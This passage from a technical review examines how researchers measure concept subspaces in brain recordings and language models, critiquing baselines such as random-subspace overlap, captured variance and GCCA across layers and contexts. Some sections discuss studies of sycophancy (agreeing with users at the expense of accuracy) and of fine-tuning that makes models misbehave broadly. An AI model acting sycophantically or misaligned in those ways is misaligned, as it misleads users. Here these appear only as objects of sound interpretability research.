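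For motor units, which reflect the commands that reach the muscles, the average was 0.85, compared with 0.41 and 0.51 in motor cortex. Some of this difference would arise by chance, because random subspaces align much better in a space with few important dimensions. Four components held 90% of the variance in motor units, while more than 75 were needed in motor cortex. The range within motor cortex is better evidence that the subspace depends on the strategy.

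The choice of test also limits what a study can find. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* compares brain activity related to oneself with activity related to a chosen prey. It draws 1,000 random subspaces from the combined covariance and counts how many have a lower index than the real data. This tests only whether the two subspaces are less aligned than expected by chance, so showing that they are more aligned would require a separate test.

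Canonical correlation is another way to look for a link between different subspaces. In *Progressively shifting patterns of co-modulation among premotor cortex neurons*, a study of three monkeys, neural activity passed through largely distinct subspaces when the monkeys performed an action and when they watched it. Canonical correlation still partly matched the two sets of activity, most closely during the movement and the final hold.

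### How much of a translation ten dimensions capture

Studies of language models often report a simpler weighted score, the share of a concept's variation that a subspace captures. Punglia and colleagues take the change v that translating a problem causes in an activation and compute |Uᵀv|²/|v|², where the columns of U form an orthonormal basis of the subspace. They average this score over problems and all 55 pairs of languages.

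This score divides by all the variation, while the alignment index divides by the most that k dimensions could capture. A captured share of 30% could correspond to an index of 1 if no k-dimensional subspace could capture more.

Punglia and colleagues made two ten-dimensional estimates of the language subspace, one from the mean activation for each language and the other from the differences between translations of the same problem. They fitted both on a corpus of competition problems and tested them on MGSM, a set of 250 school problems, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

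In every model, the captured share fell towards the middle layers and rose again near the output. The lowest values came between 51% and 67% of the way through the network. There, the subspaces from the language means captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the variation on MGSM, and those from translation differences captured 29.6% to 46.2%. On unseen problems from the first corpus, the two methods captured between 41.5% and 60.8% at the lowest point.

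A lower share in the middle layers may reflect variation spread over more dimensions, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the models represent language less strongly there. The two methods gave almost the same curve across layers, with correlations above 0.98, but this doesn't show that the subspaces are similar.

### Why captured variance is not specific

Suppose ten directions hold 30% of the variance of all activations, and the variation caused by translation is spread across directions in the same proportions as the overall variance. The ten directions then capture 30% of the variation between languages. They would also capture 30% of the variation caused by topic or tone if it were spread the same way, so we can't conclude from this figure that they have anything to do with language in particular.

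Punglia and colleagues tested this by running PCA on all the activations without using the language labels. At the same middle layers, ten principal components captured 26.5% of the variation between languages in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM-Z1. Both figures are higher than those for the subspaces based on language means. The subspaces based on translation differences did better, but only by 3.1 and 4.9 percentage points.

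Removing the subspaces didn't distinguish them from the label-free components either. Punglia and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the language, removed ten dimensions from the activations, and tested the same classifier again. These are its accuracies in percent:

| Model | Language means | Translation differences | PCA without labels | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.7 | 44.1 | 36.4 | 100 |
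| Qwen3-8B | 24.3 | 29.6 | 18.6 | 100 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 94.6 | 92.5 | 99.2 | 100 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 33.7 | 49.4 | 29.1 | 100 |

In three of the models, removing the label-free components did about as much damage as removing the language subspaces. A classifier retrained after the removal was almost always right, so most of the loss came from disrupting the original classifier.

A random subspace is as weak a baseline for captured variance as it is for overlap. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) changed a rule or a piece of evidence in a prompt and recorded the change in activations. Ten PCA directions fitted on half of the samples captured far more of the change in the other half than the 0.2% expected from a random subspace. The changes clearly share some directions, especially for rules. But the leading components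 of unrelated activations would probably also capture much more than 0.2%, so the comparison doesn't show that the directions are specific to rules or evidence.

One remedy is to remove a known source of shared variance first. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* removes variation aligned with the model's decision before comparing categories of behaviour, because PCA might otherwise return mainly decision directions. The removed variation still helps explain how an intervention changes the output, so the paper analyses it separately.

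A better remedy, where possible, is to vary only the concept. *Transformers learn factored representations* does this in small transformers trained on sequences from five independent hidden processes, each of which needs two dimensions. It varies one process at a time, holds the other four fixed, and counts the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance. After training, the counts for the five processes added up to 14, while all the data together needed 12. The sum would equal the combined count if the subspaces were fully separate, so the small difference means the processes share little. At the start of training, the sum was far larger than the combined count.

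A subspace can matter even if it explains only a small share of the variance. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) examines activations from a task in which a language model completes a sentence with the right name. The fifteen sparse-autoencoder features that the paper associates with names explain 30.7% of the variance, compared with 99.7% for the full set. The remaining features may describe other things or carry information about names in an unrecognised form.

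### High variance and use by the model

The variance along a direction depends on how activations differ between inputs, but later layers determine whether the model uses those differences. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) compares variance with use in six language models. In GPT-2 small, two directions hold 90% of the variance at the final layer, but removing the variation along them did no visible harm in a sample passage. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance, which hold 99% of it, raised perplexity from 29.3 to 269.

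Quemy also added small vectors of equal length to the final activation and used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how much the predicted distribution changed. The eight directions with the most variance gave an average of 0.12, compared with 0.56 for random directions. Eight directions chosen for their effect on the output gave 6.0.

Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports a similar failure in the middle of GPT-2. Keeping only eight dimensions, which held about 95% of the variance, raised perplexity from 47 to 3,441. This shows that the model depends on some of the discarded directions, but not that it does not use the eight that remain. In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance overlapped 4% with the 128 that best predicted the final layer's output. If that figure is projection overlap, it is close to the 3.1% expected for random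 subspaces in 4,096 dimensions.

Salfati proposes measuring a direction's importance as its variance times its sensitivity, where sensitivity is the effect of a small push along that direction. The idea is sensible, but it doesn't explain the experiment, because Salfati found that sensitivity in GPT-2 was roughly equal in all directions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance.

Quemy found that variance at the final layer was spread much more widely in Pythia-70m and the Qwen models than in GPT-2. In those models, keeping the high-variance directions worked about as well as keeping the directions that most affect the output scores. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the direction of the model's prediction is nearly orthogonal to the main axes of variance, with angles of 73 to 82 degrees at the final layer. However, a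 random direction in a high-dimensional space would also be nearly orthogonal to a few fixed axes.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) measured how much the MLPs of a language model amplify or shrink about 1,000 directions, including concept vectors. In the middle layers, directions with more variance tended to shrink less. This is a correlation, and a direction that survives to a later layer does not necessarily affect the output, but the result suggests that variance has some relevance to what the model does.

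Very uneven variance is also a problem for the alignment index. In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one direction holds more than 90% of the variance. If the other subspace contains that direction, the index is at least 0.9, however different the remaining directions are. So for a concept subspace, it is better to compute C from the concept's class means, or from pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, than from all the activations.

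To weight directions by their effect on the output, a researcher could replace C in the index with a matrix G for which δᵀGδ estimates how much a small change δ in the activation alters the predictions. Quemy used such a matrix to choose the eight directions with the large effect. At the final layer, the model's output weights and predicted probabilities determine G. At earlier layers, G also depends on how the remaining layers respond, which varies from token to token. Quemy averaged the matrix over tokens, but keeping its leading directions preserved the model's predictions no better than ordinary PCA did.

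## Are concept subspaces shared across layers?

Neighbouring layers of a transformer usually have similar subspaces, but much of this similarity comes from the residual stream, which carries earlier layers' outputs forward. Several studies find subspaces that stay fairly stable through the middle layers and change near the output. Most of them measure the directions that dominate a layer's activations, and there is much less evidence about the subspaces of individual concepts.

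### Overlap from addition alone

In the OPT family of language models, *Deja Vu* (2023) reports a cosine close to 1 between the residual stream before and after an attention or MLP step, and a cosine close to 0 between the stream and the update that the step adds. Both are possible because the update is much shorter than the stream, except in the first layer. If an update is at right angles to the stream and a fifth as long, the cosine between before and after is 1/√(1 + 0.2²), or 0.98. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (2021) describes the same contrast in image-recognition networks, where neighbouring layers are similar after the update is added but the updates themselves are not.

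The same effect applies to concepts. Suppose every layer writes a concept with equal strength along new directions perpendicular to all earlier ones. The difference between two class means is then a sum of ℓ perpendicular pieces after layer ℓ, and of m pieces after a later layer m. The cosine between these two sums is √(ℓ/m), so the projection overlap is ℓ/m. The overlap is 0.95 for layers 20 and 21, 0.5 for layers 10 and 20, and 0.25 for layers 10 and 40, even though no layer reuses a direction.

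Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, derive a similar baseline for whole activations. They use centred kernel alignment (CKA), which scores from 0 to 1 how similarly two layers arrange the same inputs. If updates are unrelated and equal in size, CKA between two layers is also ℓ/m. They combine the scores for all pairs of layers into an "effective depth", which is 1 if all the layers are identical and equals the number of layers if the layers are unrelated. Under this baseline, the effective depth is below 2 for a model of any depth.

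In 15 of the 16 language models measured, the layers were even more alike than this. Matching the real sizes of the updates did not remove the difference, but matching the correlations between updates more than removed it. Real layers therefore partly repeat what earlier layers have written. But rotating the activations at either layer leaves CKA unchanged, so we can't use it to determine whether the span stays the same.

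In their controls on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first token position changed the gap to the baseline from 24% to 41%. The vector at that position can be 310 times as long as usual and could easily dominate a principal component, so it is safer to exclude the first position when fitting subspaces.

### A fair baseline

A random-subspace null ignores what the stream carries forward. To include it, a researcher could compare an earlier layer A with a later layer B as follows:

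1. Compute the centred class means at layer A, and what each later layer up to B adds to them.
2. Apply a separate random rotation to each layer's addition. This keeps its size and the arrangement of the concept's values but changes its directions.
3. Add the rotated updates to the class means from layer A, and fit a subspace to the result in the usual way.
4. Compute its overlap with the subspace at layer A, and repeat with new rotations.

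If the real overlap is higher than this baseline, the later layers tend to write along directions already in use, and if it is lower, they tend to cancel what was there. This distinction matters for explaining an overlap, but a researcher who only wants to reuse a projection from layer A at layer B just needs the overlap to be high.

An untrained network is another possible baseline. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) uses 50 randomly initialised image networks to build a null distribution. An untrained transformer would include the effects of the inputs and the residual connections, but its updates may differ greatly in size from a trained model's.

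### What the studies compare

Three of the four main studies appeared in earlier sections. The fourth is *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni, 2026).

| Study | Models | Subspace at each layer | Rank | Score | Null for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dense SAE Latents* | Gemma 2 2B | span of frequently active dictionary vectors | varies by layer | median angle | rarely active vectors |
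| *Emergent Structured Representations* | six Llama and Qwen2.5 models | principal components while the model names objects | 95% of each layer's variance | projection overlap | none |
| *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* | 31 models | principal components on 30 text tasks | 95% of the final layer's variance | Grassmann distance | none |
| Lombardo and colleagues | eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo2 models | directions used by a trained readout | 1% to 50% of d | mean cosine | none |

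None of these subspaces belongs to one labelled concept, such as the days of the week. *Emergent Structured Representations* comes closest. The model is given a few descriptions paired with words and has to produce the word for a new description, such as "raisin" for "dried grape". The examples stay the same within a run, so the activations differ mainly in which object the new description refers to and how it is worded. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* measures dominant variance from any source. The other two studies select directions by how often they are active or how much a readout uses them, and neither criterion is specific to a concept.

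### Groups of similar layers

Most vectors in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are active on very few tokens, but some, called dense latents, are active on more than a tenth. Many dense latents in Gemma 2 2B track general properties of the text, such as the position in a sentence or the first letter of the next token. Only one pair lies mostly along the first principal component, so the dense latents together span more than the direction of highest variance.

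*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* compares layers by the subspaces that their dense latents' vectors span, counting a latent as dense if it is active on more than 20% of tokens. The principal angles are small among layers 0 to 4 and among layers 10 to 22. The last few layers differ strongly from all earlier ones. Lowering the cutoff to 10% reduces the similarity, but the same groups remain.

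The rank is uncertain even with a fixed cutoff. Most vectors active on more than 30% of tokens have a nearly opposite partner, with a cosine below −0.9. Such a pair describes one line, but the two vectors span a plane unless they are exact opposites. The plane's second direction is the small mismatch between them, and computing an orthonormal basis scales it up to unit length.

Suppose 20 vectors at each of two layers form ten pairs. If the ten lines are the same at both layers but the mismatches are unrelated, ten principal angles are near 0 degrees and ten are near 90. The median angle would be close to 0 with one more matching direction and close to 90 with one fewer. Mismatches make layers look less alike, so they can't explain the small angles within groups, but they could exaggerate the differences between groups.

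The null result in this study is also weak evidence. Each layer has about 16,000 vectors, so even if every layer had the same dictionary, two random draws of 100 rarely active vectors would share fewer than one on average, and the angles would still be large. A fairer test would pair each rarely active vector with its closest counterpart at the next layer. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) considers this kind of comparison, but cautions that directions may drift over several layers while their meanings stay the same.

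When the researchers removed the dense subspace from the activations at layer 25 and trained a new autoencoder, it learned almost no dense vectors. This is good evidence that the subspace is not an accident of one dictionary. The grouping is well supported, but we can't judge the size of the changes between layers without also knowing the angles between two dictionaries trained separately at the same layer.

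*Emergent Structured Representations* finds a similar division in Llama-3.1 70B. Projection overlap is low among roughly the first 36 to 40 layers and high among the later ones. The other five models show the same pattern, but the high overlap starts halfway through the 8-billion-parameter Llama models and after about 80% of the layers in the Qwen models.

The number of components needed for 95% of the variance rises sharply at the same point, which makes the overlaps hard to compare. If it rose from 100 to 1,000 in this 8,192-dimensional space, the overlap expected by chance would rise from 0.01 to 0.12, or by more if the variance is uneven. Part of the high overlap could also arise simply because the residual stream carries earlier layers' output forward. If each layer added an update of equal size, perpendicular to the others, layers 40 and 79 would overlap by about 0.5. Repeating the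 comparison at a fixed rank, with a separate set of objects for each of the two layers, would show how much of the division remains.

### Why fitted maps can agree when the spans differ

The same study also reports near-perfect agreement between middle and late layers from generalised canonical correlation analysis (GCCA), which extends canonical correlation to more than two sets of variables. If Xℓ holds the activations at layer ℓ, with one row per object, GCCA looks for a shared table G and a separate matrix Wℓ for each layer that minimise

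Σ ‖G − XℓWℓ‖²,

where the sum runs over layers. Each row of G gives one object's position in a shared r-dimensional space.

Because every layer has its own Wℓ, the score does not depend on where in activation space a layer represents the objects. In the earlier example, the weekday circle lies in coordinates 1 and 2 at one layer and in coordinates 3 and 4 at another. Each Wℓ selects the right pair, so both layers reproduce G exactly even though the two planes are orthogonal.

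Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, found movement of this kind in 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 small. Through the first part of the network, a rotation mapped a whole set of concept vectors from layer to layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit. Oskin fitted the rotation to ordinary tokens, so tuning to the concepts does not explain the good fit. The concepts kept their arrangement relative to one another while their directions rotated. GCCA would absorb such a rotation into Wℓ and show agreement between the layers.

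GCCA could also show agreement where there is none. The study has 1,854 objects, fewer than the activation coordinates in any of the six models, so for almost any G there is a Wℓ that reproduces it, as in the earlier example with 100 prompts. A small penalty on large weights limits this, but how much depends on the scale of the activations. The paper also compares the distances between objects at different layers, but only after mapping every layer onto the same G, so this check has the same weakness. Fitting the maps on some objects and testing them on others would be much more informative.

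The paper chooses r with a permutation test that shuffles the objects separately at each layer, which makes the test too easy to pass, just as shuffling labels separately does. It also finds much weaker agreement at r = 2,048, which it attributes to directions that depend more on context. But after centring, 1,854 objects span at most 1,853 dimensions, so at least 195 of the 2,048 directions can't come from the data.

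The better evidence about location is the overlap between the spans of the matrices Wℓ. In Llama-3.1 70B, it is higher for neighbouring layers and declines gradually with distance, so the subspace does drift. The ranks are large, and so are the overlaps expected by chance:

| Model | Layers compared | Rank | d | Chance overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 38–79 | 1,180 | 8,192 | 0.14 |
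| Llama-3.1 8B | 16–31 | 1,250 | 4,096 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3 8B | 16–31 | 1,245 | 4,096 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 1,221 | 5,120 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 1,292 | 3,584 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 1,537 | 2,048 | 0.75 |

In the smallest model, any two subspaces of this rank must share at least 1,026 dimensions, so the overlap can't be lower than 0.67.

Interventions show that these subspaces affect the model's answers. The researchers gave Llama-3.1 70B prompts whose examples had mismatched descriptions, then copied in only the subspace part of the activation from an intact prompt. Around layer 40, this restored 91% of the lost log-probability of the correct word, far more than copying random subspaces of the same rank did. When the new description was wrong, copying restored 98% around layer 42 and still restored 82% at layer 78.

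In Qwen2.5 3B, random subspaces often worked as well as the fitted ones. The paper suggests that smaller models rely less on a distinct subspace. The subspaces' high rank is a simpler explanation, because a random subspace with 1,537 of 2,048 dimensions captures, on average, about three quarters of any vector's squared length.

Each of these interventions used the subspace fitted at the layer where the copying took place. The results are evidence that each of these layers has a subspace important for the task. Showing that the layers share the same subspace would require copying activations at layer 60 using the projection from layer 40.

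### How fast the subspaces turn

In *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, the average Grassmann distance between neighbouring layers is 2.17 for GPT-2, 9.42 for Gemma-2-2B, 11.52 for Mistral-7B and 14.45 for Llama-3.2-1B. These distances don't support ranking the models by how fast their subspaces turn, because for the same typical angle, the distance grows with the square root of the rank. A distance of 2.17 could mean a typical angle of 62 degrees at rank 4 or 12 degrees at rank 100, and 14.45 could mean 37 degrees at rank 500. GPT-2's rank may well be very low, since Quemy found that two directions hold 90% of the variance at its final layer.

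The same problem affects the paper's main application. Across 25 models that convert texts into vectors for search and classification, the distance between the first and last layers had an average rank correlation of 0.64 with benchmark scores. Subspaces may rotate further in better models, or those models may just have more dimensions in their final layer. Dividing the distance by √k would help separate these two explanations.

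A layer can matter even if the subspace hardly moves there. The researchers removed the layers where the subspace moved and bent least. Removing 5% of the eligible layers this way lowered scores by 2.1% on average, compared with 4.8% for layers chosen at random. But removing 20% lowered scores by 21.3%, compared with 12.1% for random layers.

Lombardo and colleagues study the directions that help predict the next token. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b so that (I + A)h + b, passed through the model's own output step, gives nearly the same prediction as the full model. The leading right singular vectors of A are the directions of h that most affect the correction Ah + b. On average, the mean cosine between neighbouring layers rises over the first 20% of the network, stays roughly level over the next 59% and falls over the last 21%.

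This profile has the same general shape for ranks from 1% to 50% of d. Overlap between uniformly random subspaces can't produce that shape, because at a fixed rank the chance level is the same at every layer. The height of the profile is harder to interpret, because the chance level rises with rank. The formula for random subspaces gives an expected mean cosine of 0.09 at 1% of d, 0.33 at 15% and 0.64 at 50%. The number of phases is partly an assumption, since the method looks for exactly one breakpoint in each half of the network.

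Neighbouring layers can have a high cosine even if the subspace changes a lot across the whole middle section. In a 64-layer model, 59% is about 38 layers. If every step had a cosine of 0.98 and turned in a new direction, the cosine after 38 steps would be only 0.46.

Two things other than a change in what the model represents could explain the fall near the output. First, activations there need less correction, so A is probably smaller and training noise could affect its singular vectors more. Lombardo and colleagues show that their readouts predict unseen text about as well as the training text, but very different matrices can predict equally well. Training two readouts per layer on separate texts would measure the noise directly. Second, the updates near the output become up to ten times as long, and longer updates change the stream's direction more.

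### Single concepts

The most direct evidence about labelled concepts compares single directions (rank 1). *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) follows 17 types of concept through 29 model architectures, giving 493 concept-model pairs. For each pair, it compares the concept's main direction at the start and end of the range of layers in which the concept takes shape. The average cosine is 0.285, and 91.5% of the cosines are below 0.5. A cosine of 0.285 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees and a projection overlap of 0.08.

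Addition alone could produce what the paper describes as rotation. If the original direction stayed in the stream unchanged and later layers added a perpendicular part 3.4 times as long, the cosine would be 0.285. A projection fitted at the start would still capture the original part at the end, but it would miss most of what the later layers added.

Noise could also lower the cosines, especially at the start of the range, where the concept is still weak. The paper argues against noise by pointing to large changes from one layer to the next, but noisy estimates would also produce such changes. Split-half cosines at the start and end of the range would show how much of the 73 degrees is real. Even a real turn of the main direction would not show that a larger concept subspace had moved, because two layers can share a plane and differ only in which of its directions has the most variance.

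## Are concept subspaces shared across contexts and tasks?

Comparing a concept's subspace between two contexts at the same layer avoids the main difficulty of comparing layers, because neither context's activations feed into the other's. But a shared prompt template, a shared baseline or a few strong directions common to most prompts can still raise the overlap.

Five studies from 2026 make such comparisons. Feucht and colleagues compare calendar questions with ordinary addition. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* compares a model's persona across four domains. *Gotta Catch them all* compares three kinds of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) studies hierarchies such as Osaka within Japan within Eastern Asia. *Beyond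 Language* (Yuan and Su, 2026) looks for reasoning concepts that occupy the same subspace in prose, code and mathematical notation.

The last column of the table gives the expected score for uniformly random subspaces of the same ranks:

| Study | Model | Source of the subspaces | Rank | Score | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feucht and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | DAS, trained on each task | 8 to 16 | mean cosine | 0.04 to 0.06 |
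| *Emergent Misalignment* | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | SVD of differences between persona prompts | 4 and 8 | projection overlap | 0.0008 and 0.0016 |
| *Gotta Catch them all* | Gemma-2-9B-it | PCA of differences from a neutral prompt | 50 | mean cosine | 0.10 |
| Sakata and colleagues | four Llama and Qwen3 models | SVD of a linear map from child to parent | 128 to 256 | projection overlap | 0.04 to 0.05 |
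| Yuan and Su | five models with 1.6 to 8 billion parameters | PCA of concept averages over all forms | 10 | output preserved after copying | – |

### Why a ratio to chance doesn't measure sharing

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad advice can make it misbehave on unrelated questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* looks for the cause in a persona subspace that exists before the fine-tuning. The model processes the same reply twice, once after a prompt that describes the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that describes them as carefully cautious. Because the reply is the same, the difference in activations reflects the description.

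Each of the four domains (medicine, finance, sports and code) has 12 such prompt pairs. The persona subspace for a domain is the span of the four leading directions of the differences, pooled over layers 12 to 35. Prompt pairs that differ in style or topic give two more sets of subspaces. For each of persona, style and topic, the study stacks the four domain subspaces and keeps the eight leading directions as a common core.

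| Comparison | Rank | Overlap | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style between domains | 4 | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Persona between domains | 4 | 0.513 | 657 |
| Topic between domains | 4 | 0.455 | 582 |
| Persona core and style core | 8 | 0.182 | 116 |
| Persona core and topic core | 8 | 0.097 | 62 |

The paper cites the ratio of 657 as evidence that the domains share a persona core. It also concludes that persona and style are distinct, although their cores overlap 116 times as much as random subspaces would. Both conclusions can be right, because a ratio to chance is mainly a measure of how confidently we can rule out that the subspaces are unrelated.

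The ratio equals the overlap multiplied by d/k, so its maximum falls as the rank k rises. With d = 5,120, two identical subspaces have a ratio of 1,280 at rank 4, 640 at rank 8 and 80 at rank 64. Persona and style, which the paper calls distinct, therefore have a higher ratio than two identical subspaces of rank 64 would.

The paper uses the overlap itself to decide whether persona is distinct from style. Two conditions were set before the results were known. The overlap of the cores had to be below 0.30, and the overlap of persona between domains had to be more than twice as high as that of the cores. It was 2.8 times as high.

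However, this conclusion depends on the rank. If the roughly 1.5 dimensions shared by the cores lie within the four leading directions of each, the overlap at rank 4 would be 0.36, and persona would fail both conditions. The other four directions in each core may mostly describe single domains, in which case including them lowers the overlap as padding with noise would.

Only the first one or two of the eight principal-angle cosines between the persona and style cores are appreciably above zero, so the cores largely share one or two directions and are nearly orthogonal otherwise.

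Comparing the scores for persona and style between domains is also misleading, as the paper warns. Formal and casual writing differ in much the same way in medicine and in code, so style would score highly even if persona were equally real. The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. An earlier version used the same single pair of formal and casual prompts in every domain, which made the style subspaces nearly one-dimensional and almost identical. The 0.801 comes from a later version with 12 different pairs.

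### What random baselines leave out

Feucht and colleagues compare all their scores with 1,000 random pairs of rank-16 subspaces, but their best subspaces have rank 8 for months and weekdays and ranks of 14 to 16 for hours and addition. With d = 4,096, the expected mean cosine is about 0.053 for two subspaces of rank 16, 0.038 for two of rank 8, and 0.058 for one of each rank. The baseline is therefore slightly too high for months against weekdays and slightly too low for months against addition. Neither error matters much here, because the overlap between the answer subspaces rises far above the baseline around layers 16 to 20.

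A bigger concern is that subspaces may overlap because of where training starts. DAS trains a subspace so that copying its contents between prompts changes the answer as predicted. Feucht and colleagues start each subspace inside the principal components that hold at least 90% of the variance. If two tasks had the same 100 leading components, random subspaces of rank 16 within them would have a mean cosine of about 0.35. Training can move the subspaces elsewhere, but it is unlikely to move directions much if they don't affect the answer.

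Training starts the same way at every layer, so the rise in overlap around layers 16 to 20 is better evidence of sharing than its height above the random baseline. A DAS subspace for an unrelated task at the same token position would be a useful control.

*Gotta Catch them all* has a different problem, because it subtracts the same activations from all the conditions it compares. The study gives Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations that put pressure on it to agree with someone. Three prompts describe personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and a fourth describes a balanced, honest person. For each situation, the researchers subtract the activation under the fourth prompt from the activation under each of the others. They then keep 50 principal components of these differences for each kind of sycophancy, and count two subspaces as sharing a dimension if the cosine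 of a principal angle is above 0.9. At layer 18, the results were:

| Pair | Shared dimensions out of 50 | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and conflict-avoiding | 17 | 0.773 |
| Warm and approval-seeking | 13 | 0.745 |
| Approval-seeking and conflict-avoiding | 8 | 0.678 |

Random subspaces of this rank would have a mean cosine of about 0.10 and a largest cosine of about 0.24. But subtracting the honest baseline itself creates some overlap. The part of the activation that depends only on the situation cancels out, leaving the variation specific to each prompt. If that variation is independent and equally large across prompts, half of the variance in every difference comes from the honest baseline. That half is identical for all three kinds of sycophancy, so their leading components will be similar even if the personas have nothing in common.

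Subtracting the same baseline from a persona unrelated to sycophancy would show how much of the overlap comes from the shared baseline. A differently worded baseline for each persona could also test this. The ranking of the three pairs is more reliable than their scores, because the baseline affects all three. The average differences give the same ranking, with angles of about 29, 42 and 51 degrees.

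The persona study includes a more suitable baseline. It compares the activation shifts of three fine-tuned models after removing a component common to all three. The shifts score 0.90 on the study's index of sharing. The chance level based on geometry alone is 0.014, but replacing the fine-tuned weights with matched random ones gives 0.11, because removing a common component leaves correlated remainders. The observed score is still far above the random-weight baseline, but by a factor of about 8 instead of 64.

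### Which kind of sharing?

None of these comparisons shows that two contexts use the same span. The style subspaces from different domains come closest, at 0.801. The persona subspaces average 0.513, but each was estimated from only 12 pairs of prompts, and pooling 24 layers doesn't add independent prompts, so part of the difference between them may be noise.

The persona subspaces fit better into a common larger subspace, since the eight-dimensional core captures 89% to 94% of each. The paper lists 0.00078 as the chance level for this share as well, but that is far too low because the core comes from the same four subspaces. Even if the four were orthogonal, they would span 16 dimensions, and the eight-dimensional core would capture half of each on average.

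The high share also adds little to the pairwise overlaps. With an overlap near 0.5 between every pair of domains, the core would capture 87.5% on average if each pair shared two directions exactly and nothing else, and about 86% if all the subspaces were tilted evenly from each other by the observed amount.

The sycophancy subspaces share some directions but not others. *Gotta Catch them all* finds that the leading directions are almost parallel for all three kinds of sycophancy and account for about 40% of the variance. By a cosine cutoff of 0.9, the warm and conflict-avoiding kinds share 17 dimensions at layer 18 and 37 at layer 34. A caption in the paper describes this pair as 100% shared at layer 34, but 13 of the 50 dimensions there miss the cutoff.

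Concepts can be distinguishable even when their subspaces share many directions. Linear classifiers identified the three kinds of sycophancy perfectly from layer 14 onwards, since activations can occupy different positions within the same span. The researchers also created situations that should produce each kind without a persona prompt. Classifiers trained on the persona prompts did poorly on these situations at first, but reached 81.7% at layer 22 after the researchers removed a constant offset between the two sets.

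The remaining possibility is that the subspaces differ but the arrangement within them is similar. Sakata and colleagues report this for hierarchies of locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics. For each level of a hierarchy, they fitted a linear map from the activation of a child, such as Osaka, to that of its parent, Japan. The map is the Jacobian averaged over eight examples, where the Jacobian is the matrix of how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate does. The map's leading right singular vectors span the subspace in which changes to the child's activation most affect the parent's.

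These subspaces overlapped less between domains than within them. But the rank chosen for Llama 3.1 8B, 160, is higher than many levels of the hierarchies require. In that model's data, for example, people belong to 33 occupations, whose vectors span at most 33 dimensions. At least 127 of the 160 dimensions used to compute the overlap therefore don't help distinguish the occupations. Measuring the overlap between the spans of the concept vectors themselves would be more direct.

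Sakata and colleagues compared the arrangements using persistent homology, which places a ball around each point, grows all the balls at the same rate, and records when clusters merge and loops appear. The distance between the records for two hierarchies was typically 0.3 to 2.5, compared with about 4.3 between those for a hierarchy and for nouns from ordinary texts such as film reviews.

This is only moderate evidence of a common arrangement. The method doesn't match individual concepts between domains, so very different trees could look alike. It also depends on scale, and the hierarchy vectors have length 1 and come from averaging and an inverse map, whereas the nouns are raw activations from the model. This difference in processing could explain part of the gap, especially if the researchers did not rescale the noun activations. A fairer comparison would pass random groups of nouns through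 the same steps.

In Llama-3.1-8B, weekday questions and addition problems seem to use common directions but with different numbering. When Feucht and colleagues copied the answer from a weekday question into an addition problem, the model usually gave a number 4 higher than expected if Monday counts as 1, such as 10 instead of 6. Months had no such shift, perhaps because their numbering is more standard. Reading weekdays with a projection fitted on addition would require correcting for the shift.

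### Do interventions transfer?

An intervention can test directly whether a subspace from one context works in another. Feucht and colleagues did this with arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B. They took the activation from "6+8=" at layer 18 and copied part of it into a question about months. The model should then answer "February", because the sum is 14 and February is the fourteenth month counting from January. This worked in at least 40% of cases for months, weekdays and hours, and for months it worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly.

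Copying in the other direction, from "six months after August" to an addition problem, should give 14. The model gave the predicted sum in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high. An answer of March could come from a sum of 3 or 15, and copying produced different numbers in the two cases. When the model had answered the month question incorrectly, 63% of the copies still produced the right sum. The model had therefore often done the addition correctly but failed to convert the result into a month.

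These experiments are strong evidence of a common code for sums, but they don't show that the tasks have the same subspace. Feucht and colleagues copied everything in the combined span of both tasks' subspaces, which has up to 24 dimensions for months and addition. Copying could work even if the two subspaces overlapped only partly, as long as both kinds of prompt represent the sum the same way somewhere in the combined span. Repeating the experiment with one task's subspace at a time would test this.

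The model's weights provide further evidence. Each neuron in an MLP adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. At layer 18, Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons whose vectors had more than 40% of their length within the answer subspace for addition. Switching off these neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP, reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that MLP reduced it only to 86%.

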